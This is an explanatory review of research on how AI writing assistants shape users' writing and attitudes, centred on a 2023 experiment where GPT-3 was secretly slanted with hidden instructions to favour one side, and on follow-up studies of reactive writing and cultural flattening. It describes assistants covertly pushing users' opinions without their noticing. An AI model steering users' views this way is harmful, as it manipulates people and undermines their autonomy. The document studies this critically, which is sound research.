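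Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since errors fell by similar amounts in both countries. Essays written with suggestions seem to have lost cultural detail. One Indian participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while another, with suggestions, wrote about lights, sweets, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

### Would a local model help?

Sarvam-M, an Indian model that its developers had adapted for Indian languages, flattened Indians' writing much as GPT-4o did. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) gave the same tasks to 115 Indians, some of whom received suggestions from Sarvam-M. Telling the model that it was writing for an Indian didn't fix the problem. This is probably because Sarvam-M started as a general-purpose model, Mistral, and later training on Indian text did little to change what it had already learned.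 The study is not an independent replication of the first one. Its unassisted and GPT-4o groups are exactly the same size as before (24 and 36 people), so they may well be the same participants.

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, because they registered their predictions in advance and compared each person's assisted emails with one they had written alone. In the study, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote to a supervisor in their own language. Everyone wrote the first email unaided, then received a direct AI-assisted draft for one email and an indirect, apologetic draft for another. The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and other markers of indirectness per 100 words. The table shows the average change from the unaided email.

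| Writers | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

So the effect isn't limited to Western models and non-Western writers. Americans became more apologetic just as readily as the Japanese became more blunt.

Sakai and colleagues emphasise that drafts had far more influence when they clashed with the writer's culture. Simple arithmetic explains most of this. On average, between 87 and 95 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. If a share r of an email comes from the draft and the rest is in the writer's own style, then:

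shift = r × (draft's style − writer's own style)

A Japanese writer who gets an indirect draft hardly shifts, because she already writes indirectly. The formula also predicts that someone whose unaided email scored one point higher would shift about 0.9 points less. The researchers estimated 0.93 with their statistical model. This means people mostly sent the draft, whatever their own style was.

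The shifts would probably differ in size in everyday email. The researchers chose the pairs of drafts that contrasted most in style. They also found that models wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese, so an assistant that a Japanese employee normally prompts in Japanese would clash less with her style. They analysed only people who had requested both drafts, which 97 percent of the Japanese did but only 64 percent of the Americans. Some Americans who declined said they wanted to express what they really felt.

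### Changed views, changed words or saved effort

An American who sends a draft containing "I apologize for this selfish request" probably doesn't feel more selfish than before. But of these experiments, only the one on restaurant reviews asked for opinions before and after writing. Ratings rose by 0.27 stars after a review with positive suggestions and by 0.10 stars after one with negative suggestions, a difference that was not statistically significant. The suggestions clearly changed the reviews more than the ratings. But the experiment had only 38 participants, too few to rule out a small change of opinion, and some may have stuck to their first rating.

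Some writers notice when their text drifts from their opinion. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), Bhat and colleagues studied people reviewing films with a slanted assistant. One who disliked the film complained that negative views were "coming out positively". Writers who already agreed with the slant mostly didn't notice it. Slanted suggestions may therefore exaggerate opinions more often than they reverse them, since people are more likely to catch a phrase they disagree with.

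If negative suggested replies had soured people's mood or opinions in the chat experiments, the messages they typed themselves should have become more negative too. But when Hohenstein and colleagues removed the suggested replies from the transcripts, the differences in tone between the groups almost disappeared. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), Mieczkowski and colleagues similarly found that suggested replies were more positive than human messages but did not affect the messages people wrote themselves. In the experiment with 219 pairs, people did type more positive messages when their partner used more suggested replies, but they may simply have been responding to a friendlier partner.

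It is harder to tell whether people chose different words because they saw the suggestions or because accepting them saved typing. If people had wanted only to finish quickly, their captions should have been shortest when they had to type every letter. Those captions were the longest, which rules out the simplest explanation based on effort. Saving effort could still affect individual words, since a writer with a long caption in mind might drop "green" because "tennis" is a tap away. None of these experiments separated the two causes by showing people the same suggestions but making them type out any they wanted to use.

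The findings from the essays on food and festivals are the least certain. None of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, but three of the 36 with suggestions did. Christmas rose only from 12.5 to 13.9 percent of essays. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Nobody had asked the participants for their favourites beforehand, so the three who chose sushi may already have preferred it.

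Detecting a small change in attitude requires many more people. Researchers need about 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of finding a d of 0.2 between them. The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues had groups that large, but these experiments did not.

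## The 2023 experiment on social media essays

AIhub, a website about AI research, described the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues as the first study to show that writing with an AI tool can sway a person's opinions. There is strong evidence that the tool changed people's writing, and good but more limited evidence that it changed their attitudes. It is still unclear why their attitudes changed.

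### Persuasion without a message

Jakesch and colleagues' concept of latent persuasion extends the idea of a nudge from choices to opinions. A nudge, such as putting the salad first in a canteen, makes one choice more convenient. Unlike ordinary persuasion, it needs no message crafted to convince an audience.

The influence is latent because a writer who sees one suggestion at a time can't tell which opinions the model rarely produces. The developers may not know either, because the slant can arise by accident and can differ between users, products and topics.

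The researchers deliberately built in a strong slant to find out what this kind of influence could do, so the experiment didn't test the effects of an accidental one.

### Building the slanted assistant

Participants saw a mock page from Reddit, a discussion website, with a post asking whether social media is good for society. The researchers found the topic on ProCon.org, which collects arguments on disputed questions. They wanted a politically relevant topic on which few people had fixed opinions.

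The suggestions came from a version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model. The researchers first tried to slant it by fine-tuning (training it further on selected examples), but it didn't consistently favour the intended side. The two hidden instructions, one before the participant's text and one just before the last sentence, worked better. The software removed both before displaying the suggestion.

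A suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after the writer paused. Half of that delay was built into the editor, and the rest was the model's response time. The words appeared letter by letter, with irregular delays, as if someone were typing alongside the writer. Anyone who disliked a suggestion could press a key to get another.

To check the slant, the researchers had people label a sample of the suggestions. When the model wrote a full sentence, 86 percent of its suggestions supported the intended side and 8 percent were balanced. When it completed a sentence the writer had begun, the writer's words limited what it could plausibly add, and only 62 percent of its suggestions supported the intended side, while 19 percent were balanced.

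### Most writers used the assistant selectively

On average, people with an assistant typed 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. About 25 percent were mixed, usually because the writer typed the first few words and accepted the rest, and 11.5 percent came entirely from the model. These figures are shares of the finished text, not how often people accepted suggestions.

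The averages conceal large differences between people. About one in four accepted nothing, while one in ten had more than 75 percent of their post written by the model. People also accepted more when they agreed with the assistant:

| Writer's own view | Typed alone | Mixed | Accepted whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the assistant's | 59% | 27% | 15% |
| Neutral | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| Opposed to the assistant's | 72% | 21% | 8% |

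At least some people were reading the suggestions and turning down those they disagreed with. Otherwise, their opinions should have made no difference to how much text they accepted. Still, even the writers who disagreed took text from the assistant in nearly three in ten sentences.

The table probably exaggerates how much agreement mattered. Writers reported their earlier views only after the task, and the assistants shifted those reports by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people in the top row may have started out neutral, accepted many suggestions, and then remembered having agreed all along.

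### A large change in the posts

The assistants clearly changed what people wrote, and answers to the later survey changed in the same direction:

| Measure | No assistant | Favourable assistant | Critical assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences arguing that social media is good | 28% | 45% | 18% |
| Sentences arguing that it is bad | 36% | 25% | 53% |
| Survey answer: good for society | 35% | 45% | 26% |
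| Survey answer: not good for society | 33% | 25% | 41% |

Jakesch and colleagues report that people were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side as people who wrote alone. This is true of the odds, which are the share of sentences that make an argument divided by the share that don't. For the favourable assistant:

odds ratio = (0.45 / 0.55) / (0.28 / 0.72) ≈ 2.1

With the assistant that favored social media, the share of sentences arguing that social media is good rose from 28 to 45 percent, a factor of about 1.6. With the critical assistant, the share arguing that it is bad rose by a factor of about 1.5.

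The researchers also scored each sentence as 1 if it argued that social media is good, −1 if it argued that social media is bad, and 0 otherwise. Each assistant moved the average score about 0.29 from the control group's, an effect size (d) of 0.5. The researchers call this large, but by convention it is medium. Posts averaged about six sentences, so the change was slightly smaller than if one sentence per post had switched sides.

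Most of this change could have come directly from accepted text, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that accepted suggestions were as slanted as the ones the raters labelled, and that people would otherwise have written like the control group. Score a sentence 1 if it takes the assistant's side and −1 if it takes the other. Full suggested sentences then average between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on whether the unclassified ones were opposed or merely irrelevant. Completed sentences average between 0.43 and 0.62. Multiplying by their shares of the text gives:

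- sentences accepted whole: 0.115 × (0.80 to 0.86) ≈ 0.09 to 0.10
- mixed sentences: 0.25 × (0.43 to 0.62) ≈ 0.11 to 0.16

Together they account for 0.20 to 0.25 of the 0.29. This is probably an overestimate, because people tended to accept suggestions they agreed with and might have written something similar themselves. If so, the assistants must also have influenced the sentences people typed on their own.

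### Was it just convenience?

Participants earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, so they had a reason to hurry. Some may have accepted suggestions just to reach five sentences.

To test whether convenience explained the effect, Jakesch and colleagues compared people by how long they spent writing. The assistants moved the average opinion in the posts by 0.38 among those who took less than 160 seconds, and by 0.20 (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes, which is ample time to write five sentences. The researchers conclude that convenience contributed to the effect but doesn't explain all of it.

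That conclusion is reasonable, but writing time is a poor measure of convenience. Accepting a suggestion saves typing, so people who accepted many would finish early and have slanted posts even if they had considered every word. This would make the effect look larger among fast writers. A slow writer may have spent three minutes on her first two sentences and then accepted the rest because she was tired. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to write quickly or slowly, so the two groups may have differed in typing skill or in how much they cared about the subject. A better test would randomly vary how much effort people save by accepting a suggestion.

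### A smaller change in attitudes

The assistants changed people's survey responses less than their posts. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by d = 0.22 and the critical one by d = 0.19, both statistically significant. About ten more people in every 100 said that social media is good for society after using the favourable assistant, and about nine fewer after using the critical one. With about 500 people per group, each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.12, so the true effects could be as small as 0.1 or as large as 0.3.

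The two groups moved in opposite directions by nearly equal amounts, so interruption can't explain this pattern. If pausing to look at grey text had made people dislike technology, both assistants should have made them more critical of social media.

A desire to look consistent might explain some of the effect on people's survey answers. Someone who has just posted five sentences in praise of social media may feel awkward telling the same researchers that it does more harm than good. The researchers put a few other questions between the essay and the main survey question, but those wouldn't make people forget what they had written.

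### Few people noticed the slant

Afterwards, the researchers asked people with an assistant whether its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Among those whose views it contradicted, 52 percent agreed and 30 percent disagreed, compared with 80 percent and 10 percent among those whose views it supported. Most people in both groups also considered the assistant "knowledgeable", including 84 percent of those it agreed with and 66 percent of those it didn't.

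However, the question about balance also asks whether the suggestions were reasonable. A person who noticed that every suggestion favoured one side might still answer "agree" because each one seemed reasonable. The 30 and 10 percent figures therefore probably underestimate how many people noticed.

The researchers also asked whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" the writer's thinking and argument. About 34 percent of those it agreed with said yes, as did 20 percent of those it contradicted. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of its influence. That is clearly true of its influence on their writing, since most people accepted some slanted text, but it is less clear for their attitudes. A net change of about ten answers in a hundred requires only one person in ten to change their mind, and at least twice as many said that the assistant had influenced them,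 so most of those who said it hadn't may have been right.

### Did people answer to please the researchers?

In response to the concern about demand effects, the researchers say that few participants had guessed the hypothesis. When asked about the study's purpose, most thought it was about opinions on social media or the use of writing assistants. Only about 14 percent mentioned that the assistant might affect people's opinions.

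Even if everyone who guessed the experiment's purpose had answered "yes" to be helpful, that wouldn't explain the whole difference between the groups. With survey answers scored as 1 for "yes", 0 for neutral and −1 for "no", the control group averaged 0.02 and the favourable group 0.20, a difference of 0.18. If 14 percent of the favourable group had guessed the purpose and all answered "yes", but would otherwise have answered like the control group, the average would rise by only 0.14 × (1 − 0.02), or about 0.14. Real compliance is probably much lower. In a sharing game run by Woodley and colleagues, people who knew that the researchers expected generosity gave away nearly the same amount as people who had been told nothing.

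The main weakness in this argument is that the 14 percent figure may be too low, because some people may have suspected the purpose without mentioning it. Those who had an assistant were probably also more likely to guess than those who didn't. If 20 percent of the favourable group guessed, they could just about account for the result, but only if nearly all of them went along with the purpose they suspected, which is hard to believe.

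### New arguments or social pressure

Jakesch and colleagues consider three ways the assistants might have changed people's attitudes: giving them new information, exerting social pressure, or changing what they did.

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contained arguments people hadn't thought of. The researchers doubt that this fully explains the effect. They reason that good arguments should persuade a writer gradually, whereas the posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence and by a similar amount throughout. They also point out that most people didn't notice the slant.

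Neither point is strong evidence against the idea that new information changed people's attitudes. A writer can accept a slanted opening sentence without being persuaded by it, so the posts show when people accepted text but not when their attitudes changed. The survey measured attitudes only once, at the end. A person can also learn from an argument without noticing that all the suggested arguments favor the same side.

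Of the three explanations, social pressure has the least support. Under this explanation, people went along with the assistant as they might with a colleague whose approval they wanted. The researchers cite the high ratings for expertise as evidence. But people can believe a source because they think it is knowledgeable, without wanting to please it, so those ratings fit the information explanation at least as well. The editor also presented the assistant as a tool with no name or personality, and people's comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to follow it.

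### How writing something might change what a person believes

The researchers favour an explanation based on behaviour. The suggestions interrupted people, made them spend time on the assistant's argument, and led many of them to put it in their posts. Their beliefs may then have changed to match what they had written, which two well-known psychological theories could explain.

According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people partly work out their own attitudes by observing what they do, much as an onlooker would. For example, a woman who has never thought much about social media might read her finished post, see that it is mostly positive, and conclude that she is in favour. Greenwald (1975) quotes Bem and a colleague as limiting this to cases where inner cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable", which would exclude people who already have a firm opinion.

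Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding two thoughts that don't fit together, such as "I believe social media is harmful" and "I have just written that it is good". One way to relieve it is to change the belief. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, describe the amount of dissonance as depending on

D / (D + C)

where D stands for everything that clashes with what the person said and C for everything that justifies having said it. For instance, if D is 4 and C is 1, the ratio is 0.8. A better excuse that raises C to 12 would lower the ratio to 0.25. The theory therefore makes a surprising prediction, which is that people who get a larger reward for saying something they don't believe will change their minds less.

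To test it, Festinger and Carlsmith had students at Stanford University spend an hour filling trays with spools and turning pegs. They then paid some of the students to tell a woman in the waiting room that the tasks had been fun. Later, an interviewer asked all the students to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The average rating was −0.45 among those who had told no lie, −0.05 among those who had lied for $20, and +1.35 among those who had lied for $1.

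The analysis included only 20 students from each group. The researchers excluded another 11, seven of them from the $1 group. Two of those seven had told the woman that the experiment was really boring, so leaving them out may have made the effect look larger.

A far bigger test produced mixed results. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some had to write arguments for an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition fees. Others received the same request with a reminder that they were free to refuse, and a third group wrote about other policies. Students who argued for the unpopular policy after the reminder favoured it more than those who wrote about something else (d = 0.26). But the reminder itself made no difference to their attitudes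 (d = −0.03), even though it made them feel freer to decline. Many dissonance researchers had considered free choice essential, because people who had no choice can use that to excuse what they wrote.

### Testing these theories against the essays

The tuition experiment makes the result of Jakesch and colleagues more plausible, because it shows that writing a one-sided text can shift attitudes by about as much as their assistants did. It also makes their result look fairly large, because the students had instructions to argue for one side, whereas people with a slanted assistant could write whatever they liked and typed most of their sentences themselves. This may be because people's opinions about social media are easier to change than their opinions about their own tuition fees.

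Dissonance probably explains only part of the effect on the essay writers. The people whose views the assistant contradicted were the most likely to feel it, but they accepted the least text. They also had an easy excuse, since they were doing a short paid task and the software had supplied the words. *Dissonance and self-perception*, a review and experiment from 1977, proposes that self-perception applies when people endorse a position they find acceptable, and dissonance when they endorse one they reject. By that rule, self-perception should apply to more of the essay writers, because the researchers chose a topic on which people had mixed views.

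People may also have persuaded themselves. Festinger and Carlsmith describe earlier studies by Janis and King in which people who improvised a speech against their own view changed their opinions more than people who read out a prepared one. Janis and King thought the speakers convinced themselves by coming up with arguments. Vaidis and colleagues say the same process might explain their own result. Adding their own reason to a suggested opening is more like improvising a speech than accepting a whole suggested sentence is, which is more like reading a prepared one. If self-persuasion matters, the sentences people wrote jointly with the model, and those they typed themselves after accepting a suggestion, may have done more to change attitudes than the text that came entirely from the model.

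Jakesch and colleagues cite the model's strong influence on people who often accepted its suggestions as support for a behavioural explanation. But the researchers randomly assigned only who had an assistant, and participants chose whether to use it. People who already leaned towards the assistant's side accepted more suggestions, so their views may have led them to accept suggestions, rather than the suggestions changing their views.

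The two theories make opposite predictions about what happens when people are reminded of their initial opinion. As Greenwald explains, the reminder should increase the change in opinion if dissonance is the cause, because it makes the contradiction more obvious. If self-perception is the cause, the reminder should reduce the change, because people who know what they think have less need to infer it. Researchers could test this in a future experiment by asking a random half of the writers for their opinion just before they start. Later researchers have studied other parts of the question by analysing the same keystroke logs and by comparing slanted suggestions with static arguments.

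### How far the result applies

Three features of the experiment probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary product. The assistants had a much stronger slant than most companies would build by accident. The topic was mild, and people's views on abortion or immigration may be harder to change. And participants were paid to finish a task for strangers, so they had less reason to care about what they posted than someone writing under their own name.

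Today's models could have a larger or smaller effect than GPT-3, the model used in the experiment. They are far more capable, and can write more persuasive arguments and fit them more smoothly to what the writer has typed. But they may also be harder to slant with a one-line instruction, or may include more opposing arguments.

Jakesch and colleagues argue that their design could also understate the effect of everyday use, because participants used the assistant only once. The effect might grow with repeated use, but people might also learn to ignore the suggestions or run out of new arguments that could persuade them.

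Participants took the survey minutes after writing the essay, so it can't show whether the change in attitudes lasted even a day. In their discussion of ethics, the researchers call the shift probably "transient, inconsequential" and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising. They still invited everyone back for a follow-up that explained the experiment and linked to arguments on both sides, and 1,469 people completed it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) has since tested much longer exposure, though with a chatbot rather than a writing assistant.

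## What writers do when a suggestion appears

The 2023 experiment measured people's posts and survey answers, but it couldn't show what they were thinking when the grey text appeared. In *Reactive Writers*, published in March 2026, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré, Naaman and Jakesch investigated this by interviewing 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant and reanalysing the keystroke logs of the original experiment. Three of the four had worked on that experiment, so their study is a closer look at the same result, not an independent check.

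Researchers found that people wrote largely by reacting to suggestions instead of working out their own ideas. They call this "reactive writing."

### Watching a replay

The 19 participants lived in the United States or Britain. Each did much the same writing task as in the original experiment. Straight afterwards, they joined a video call and watched a replay of their own session, showing the text, the cursor and the suggestions. The interviewer paused the replay at key moments, such as when the person accepted or rejected a suggestion, and asked what they had been thinking and what they had planned to write. The researchers revealed the suggestions' slant only after the interview.

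Watching a replay makes it harder for people to misremember what happened, but they still have to reconstruct what they were thinking. Some of the questions were also leading, such as "What did the suggestion make you think?", which implies that it made them think something. Because all 19 people had an assistant, the interviews can't show how they would have written without one.

### From "what do I think?" to "do I agree?"

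Theories of writing usually start with a writer searching her memory for something to say, and the participants began this way too. One recalled making friends during the pandemic, for example. But when they paused to put a sentence together, a suggestion appeared within a second or two and captured their attention. A trained writer (P6) said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." P6 started typing fast to stop the suggestions from appearing.

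Judging a sentence takes less effort than composing one, so people stopped asking themselves what they thought and asked whether they agreed with the suggestion. That test is much easier to pass, because writers can agree with many points they would never have chosen to make. P15 had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment. P15 said, "Ultimately, no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!"

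After accepting a suggestion, people edited it to sound like themselves. One participant, P7, deleted "overall" from the suggested sentence "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms. P7 also found the accepted sentences generic, so they added personal experience to explain "'why' I said it". By then, P7 was treating the assistant's claim as something they had said themselves.

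The researchers suggest that if writers persuade themselves, they would most likely do so in this last step. The interviews can't confirm this, because the researchers don't report participants' attitudes before and after writing.

### Pressing tab without reading the whole sentence

Two participants, P1 and P2, said they read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant, and after about four sentences began pressing tab "without reading the entire sentence". The researchers attribute this single quotation to both people, so it's unclear who said it and whether the other person did exactly the same.

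Two accounts show that writers can start checking suggestions less, even when they know an interview will follow. The accounts suggest that this happens because writers check the first suggestions and find nothing wrong. These writers began checking less within a few minutes, but they may simply have wanted to finish.

The interviews can't show how often writers accept suggestions without reading them. Even if the 19 participants had been a random sample of writers, two out of 19 would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1 to 33 percent. The interviewers also may not have asked everyone "How much of the suggestion did you read?", because the interview guide listed it only as one of several sample questions. And writers who didn't read the entire sentence may still have read part of it, or read it later.

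The researchers could use the keystroke logs to partially test whether people read suggestions less as their trust grows. If so, the delay between a suggestion appearing and the first press of the tab key should shrink over a session, for suggestions of equal length. They don't report this.

Interviews probably also miss some cases, because people may forget that they didn't read something or be embarrassed to admit it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an assistant that sometimes offered sentences with deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes. All of them noticed mistakes, and in interviews they described correcting or avoiding the flawed suggestions. Judging by the logs, though, some people accepted flawed suggestions and left them unchanged, which nobody mentioned. They may have read those sentences for content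 and missed the mistakes, so an uncorrected mistake doesn't prove that the writer didn't read the sentence.

Half of those 48 people had watched a video that explained how the assistant worked as well as how to use it. The researchers expected them to be more careful, but their letters contained more errors (d = 0.67).

Students accept flawed suggestions too. In an experiment reported in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), 129 students each received eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal they had written. Four of the suggestions were deliberately flawed, including one that cited nonexistent references.

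| Students had to | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject each suggestion | 65% | 81% |
| Also justify each decision in writing | 41% | 86% |

The students who only had to choose accepted sound suggestions more often than flawed ones by 16 percentage points. Having to give a reason widened the gap to 45 points, so many of the students who only chose could probably have spotted the flaws if they had looked harder. Tao and colleagues also cite a survey by Mujeeb and colleagues in which 35 percent of 156 Pakistani students said they accepted AI suggestions without evaluating them critically. That figure may include students who read the suggestions in full but didn't question them, so it doesn't show how many accepted suggestions unread.

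### A third of the text, but little time saved

In the logs of the original experiment, people with an assistant got about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner than people without one, in roughly 249 seconds compared with 269. The median writer with an assistant accepted 28 of 112 words and took 213 seconds, 10 percent less than the median writer without one.

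The contrast is less striking than it looks, because typing is only part of writing. If the median writer types 40 words a minute, typing 28 words would take 42 seconds. Even accepting them instantly would have saved only 18 percent of the 237 seconds that the median unassisted writer needed. The actual saving was 24 seconds, about 18 seconds less than that maximum, and this shortfall still needs explaining.

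People probably spent that time reading and judging suggestions. Suggestions were on the screen for 109 to 112 seconds per session, and people weren't typing then, because typing made the suggestions disappear. People without an assistant also paused, so the researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared for them and got a total of 72 seconds. They conclude that people with an assistant spent at least 37 to 42 seconds evaluating suggestions (the rounded figures give 37 to 40). They call this a minimum because people may also have read suggestions during pauses they would otherwise have spent thinking. But some of the extra time may have gone on pressing tab for each word or waiting for a different suggestion.

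The data also have problems. The researchers removed incomplete logs and sessions with unusual timings, which left 1,291 of the original 1,506 sessions. This excluded about 17 percent of the people with an assistant but only 9 percent of those without one, so the groups may no longer be comparable. The statistics for the time saved also imply about 1,515 sessions, more than the original experiment had.

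The time saved would differ with other assistants. In Agarwal and colleagues' study of Indian and American essays, people used a newer model, accepted more text, and saved far more time.

### Suggested topics in words people typed themselves

The researchers also traced topics from the suggestions to the finished posts. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to propose topics for a sample of the text. Software grouped its proposals, and two researchers refined the groups into 20 topics, such as "privacy" and "mental health". The researchers then used GPT-4o to assign topics to short pieces of text. They checked that samples of its labels were plausible, but they don't report how often people would have chosen the same labels.

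The two assistants' suggestions covered different topics, and so did the posts people wrote with them. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the text in posts written with it. People who used the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections and about friends and family.

Some of this is just accepted text, so the researchers repeated their analysis with only the words that people had typed themselves:

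| Association | All text | Typed by the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of the text when a topic's share of suggestions is 10 points higher | 6.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after seeing at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

People typed about 44 percent of the extra words themselves (1.95 of 4.43). If, for example, 20 percent of people would type something about privacy without a suggestion about it, odds 1.65 times as high would raise that to about 29 percent.

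However, these figures don't measure how much the suggestions influenced what people wrote. The assistant continued whatever the writer had typed, so a person writing about addiction would get more suggestions about addiction. Some of the words people typed also merely finished a sentence the assistant had begun.

The difference between the two assisted groups is better evidence because the researchers assigned the assistants at random and excluded about the same share of each group. It shows that the assistants changed which topics appeared in the posts. To show that the assistants also changed which topics people typed about, the researchers would need to compare what the two groups typed on each topic. They plot those figures but don't test the difference.

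In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) avoided this problem by preparing the suggestions in advance, so participants' writing couldn't affect the suggestions. They asked 47 people to write about a short story and compared every response with a prepared AI text, including responses from people who hadn't seen it. People who had seen a complete AI answer wrote responses that were closer to it in wording and sentiment. Some of that similarity may be plain copying.

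The topic analysis in *Reactive Writers* was exploratory. The researchers searched the logs for patterns that the interviews had led them to expect, and they could have defined topics or divided the texts in many other reasonable ways. This made them more likely to find support for their ideas than if they had fixed the test in advance. They also divided the unassisted posts into sentences but the assisted ones at the writer's pauses, which makes comparisons with the control group less reliable.

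### Rejected suggestions can still influence the text

A writer can reject a suggestion and still write about its topic. P12 disagreed with one and said "it made me want to push back at it", then wrote about the same topic from the opposite side.

The earlier study of film reviewers, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, includes an even clearer case of a rejected suggestion influencing what someone wrote. The assistant suggested "but the writing is also pretty good" to a reviewer with mixed feelings about the film. The reviewer rejected the praise but wrote that "the writing of the film was weird", and later explained that seeing the word "writing" had prompted the idea. The same reviewer had first called the film "okay-ish", but got annoyed after repeated suggestions that it was very good and wrote that it was "not good".

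Acceptance rates therefore miss some of an assistant's influence. Average shifts in opinion can miss some too, because writers pushed away from the assistant's side offset those drawn towards it.

This kind of influence seems to depend on whether the writer already has something to say. The 14 film reviewers sometimes preferred the assistant's wording to their own, but the researchers never saw any of them drop an idea they had already formed in favour of a suggested one. One reviewer avoided reading the suggestions so as not to lose their train of thought. A clear plan may therefore protect a writer fairly well from this influence, while a writer who is stuck may take their next topic from a suggestion.

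### Why people felt in control

Participants in *Reactive Writers* generally felt in control of their writing because they could reject, edit or delete anything. When the interviewer asked P7 whether the assistant had influenced the post, P7 said no, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

But writers who choose among suggestions don't choose which ones they see. Suppose a writer working on a post about social media agrees with 60 percent of the arguments on each side, and accepts every suggestion she agrees with. If an assistant shows her five arguments for each side, she will accept about three of each. If it shows her one in favour and nine against, she will accept about five against and at most one in favour. The second post will be one-sided, even though she applied the same standard both times and agreed with everything she accepted.

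The researchers compare this to agenda-setting, the theory that news organisations have more influence over which issues people think about than over their opinions on those issues.

Rejecting some suggestions doesn't show that the others had no influence, but P7 may still have been right. Before any suggestions appeared, P7 had planned to write about how social media helps people with shared interests find each other, so a favourable post was likely anyway.

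The claim in the researchers' summary that writers did not notice the assistant's influence is too strong. P5 noticed during the task that the suggestions were "skewed". P1 said that one suggestion had "kinda convinced me" that social media does more harm than good. P2 could see that the post had moved away from a neutral starting point, and didn't mind. P1 and P2 were also the two who stopped reading whole sentences, but two people are too few to show a causal link. The writers may have noticed some of the influence only when they watched the replay.

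P2 was comfortable with the change partly because "I could take it back". That is true, but it only helps a writer who later rereads the text and disagrees with something in it. If her opinion has shifted along with her post, she will see nothing to correct.

### Assistants that don't take sides

The researchers limit their strongest conclusions to slanted assistants like theirs. But an unslanted assistant could still interrupt people. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) studied 401 people who wrote either about things they were grateful for or a letter to thank someone. About half got inline suggestions from GPT-4o, which had no instruction to argue for anything. The rest got questions to help them reflect, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby.

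The inline suggestions sometimes disrupted people's writing. Unlike the participants in *Reactive Writers*, people who accepted more of them also felt less in control and felt less ownership of the text. A thank-you letter is more personal than a post about social media, which may explain the difference. Perhaps people who cared less about the task also accepted more text and felt less attached to it. People who got questions felt more ownership of the text. The researchers assigned the two kinds of help at random, so this result is better evidence that the kind of help matters.

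Wang (2026), in *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing*, argues that a suggestion can do harm by ending the writer's thinking too early, even if it is correct and she fully understands it. In one of Wang's examples, an author has written that a certain mechanism explains why a result keeps recurring, but her evidence shows only that it recurs. While fixing the sentence, she goes back to her notes and starts to doubt whether the reports she had grouped together describe the same thing. Then a model offers a sentence that drops the claim about the mechanism. The new sentence is accurate, so she accepts it and moves on, leaving the reports grouped as they were. Reading the suggestion more carefully wouldn't have helped, because it contained no error for her to find.

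This is a philosophical argument, and its strength depends on how often the abandoned line of thought would have produced a useful idea. Suggestions can also prompt new thoughts, as they did for P16, who said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without them. When people get help may matter more than whether they use it. Wang cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which writers' ideas were more similar to a model's suggestions when they used the model from the start than when they first worked alone.

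## The experiments on political issues, static arguments and warnings

Reading several arguments for standardised school tests may make someone like the tests a little more, even without a writing assistant. The 2023 experiment had no group that only read arguments, so it couldn't show what writing with the assistant added. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) included such a group, used more political topics, and tested whether warning people about the assistant's slant protects them.

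The researchers ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total and registered their plans in advance. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman had also worked on the 2023 experiment, so the new study extends the team's earlier result and isn't an independent check on it.

### Half a point on a five-point scale

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. One group wrote alone. A second group wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests and which offered suggestions about 24 words long. A third group had no assistant but read a static list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then took a survey about the tests and several unrelated topics, which made the study's purpose harder to guess. These details come from *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan,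 2026), which includes an interview with Williams-Ceci.

The survey's scale ran from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure". People who had used a slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its side than people who had written alone, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Dolan gives nearly the same figure for the first experiment.

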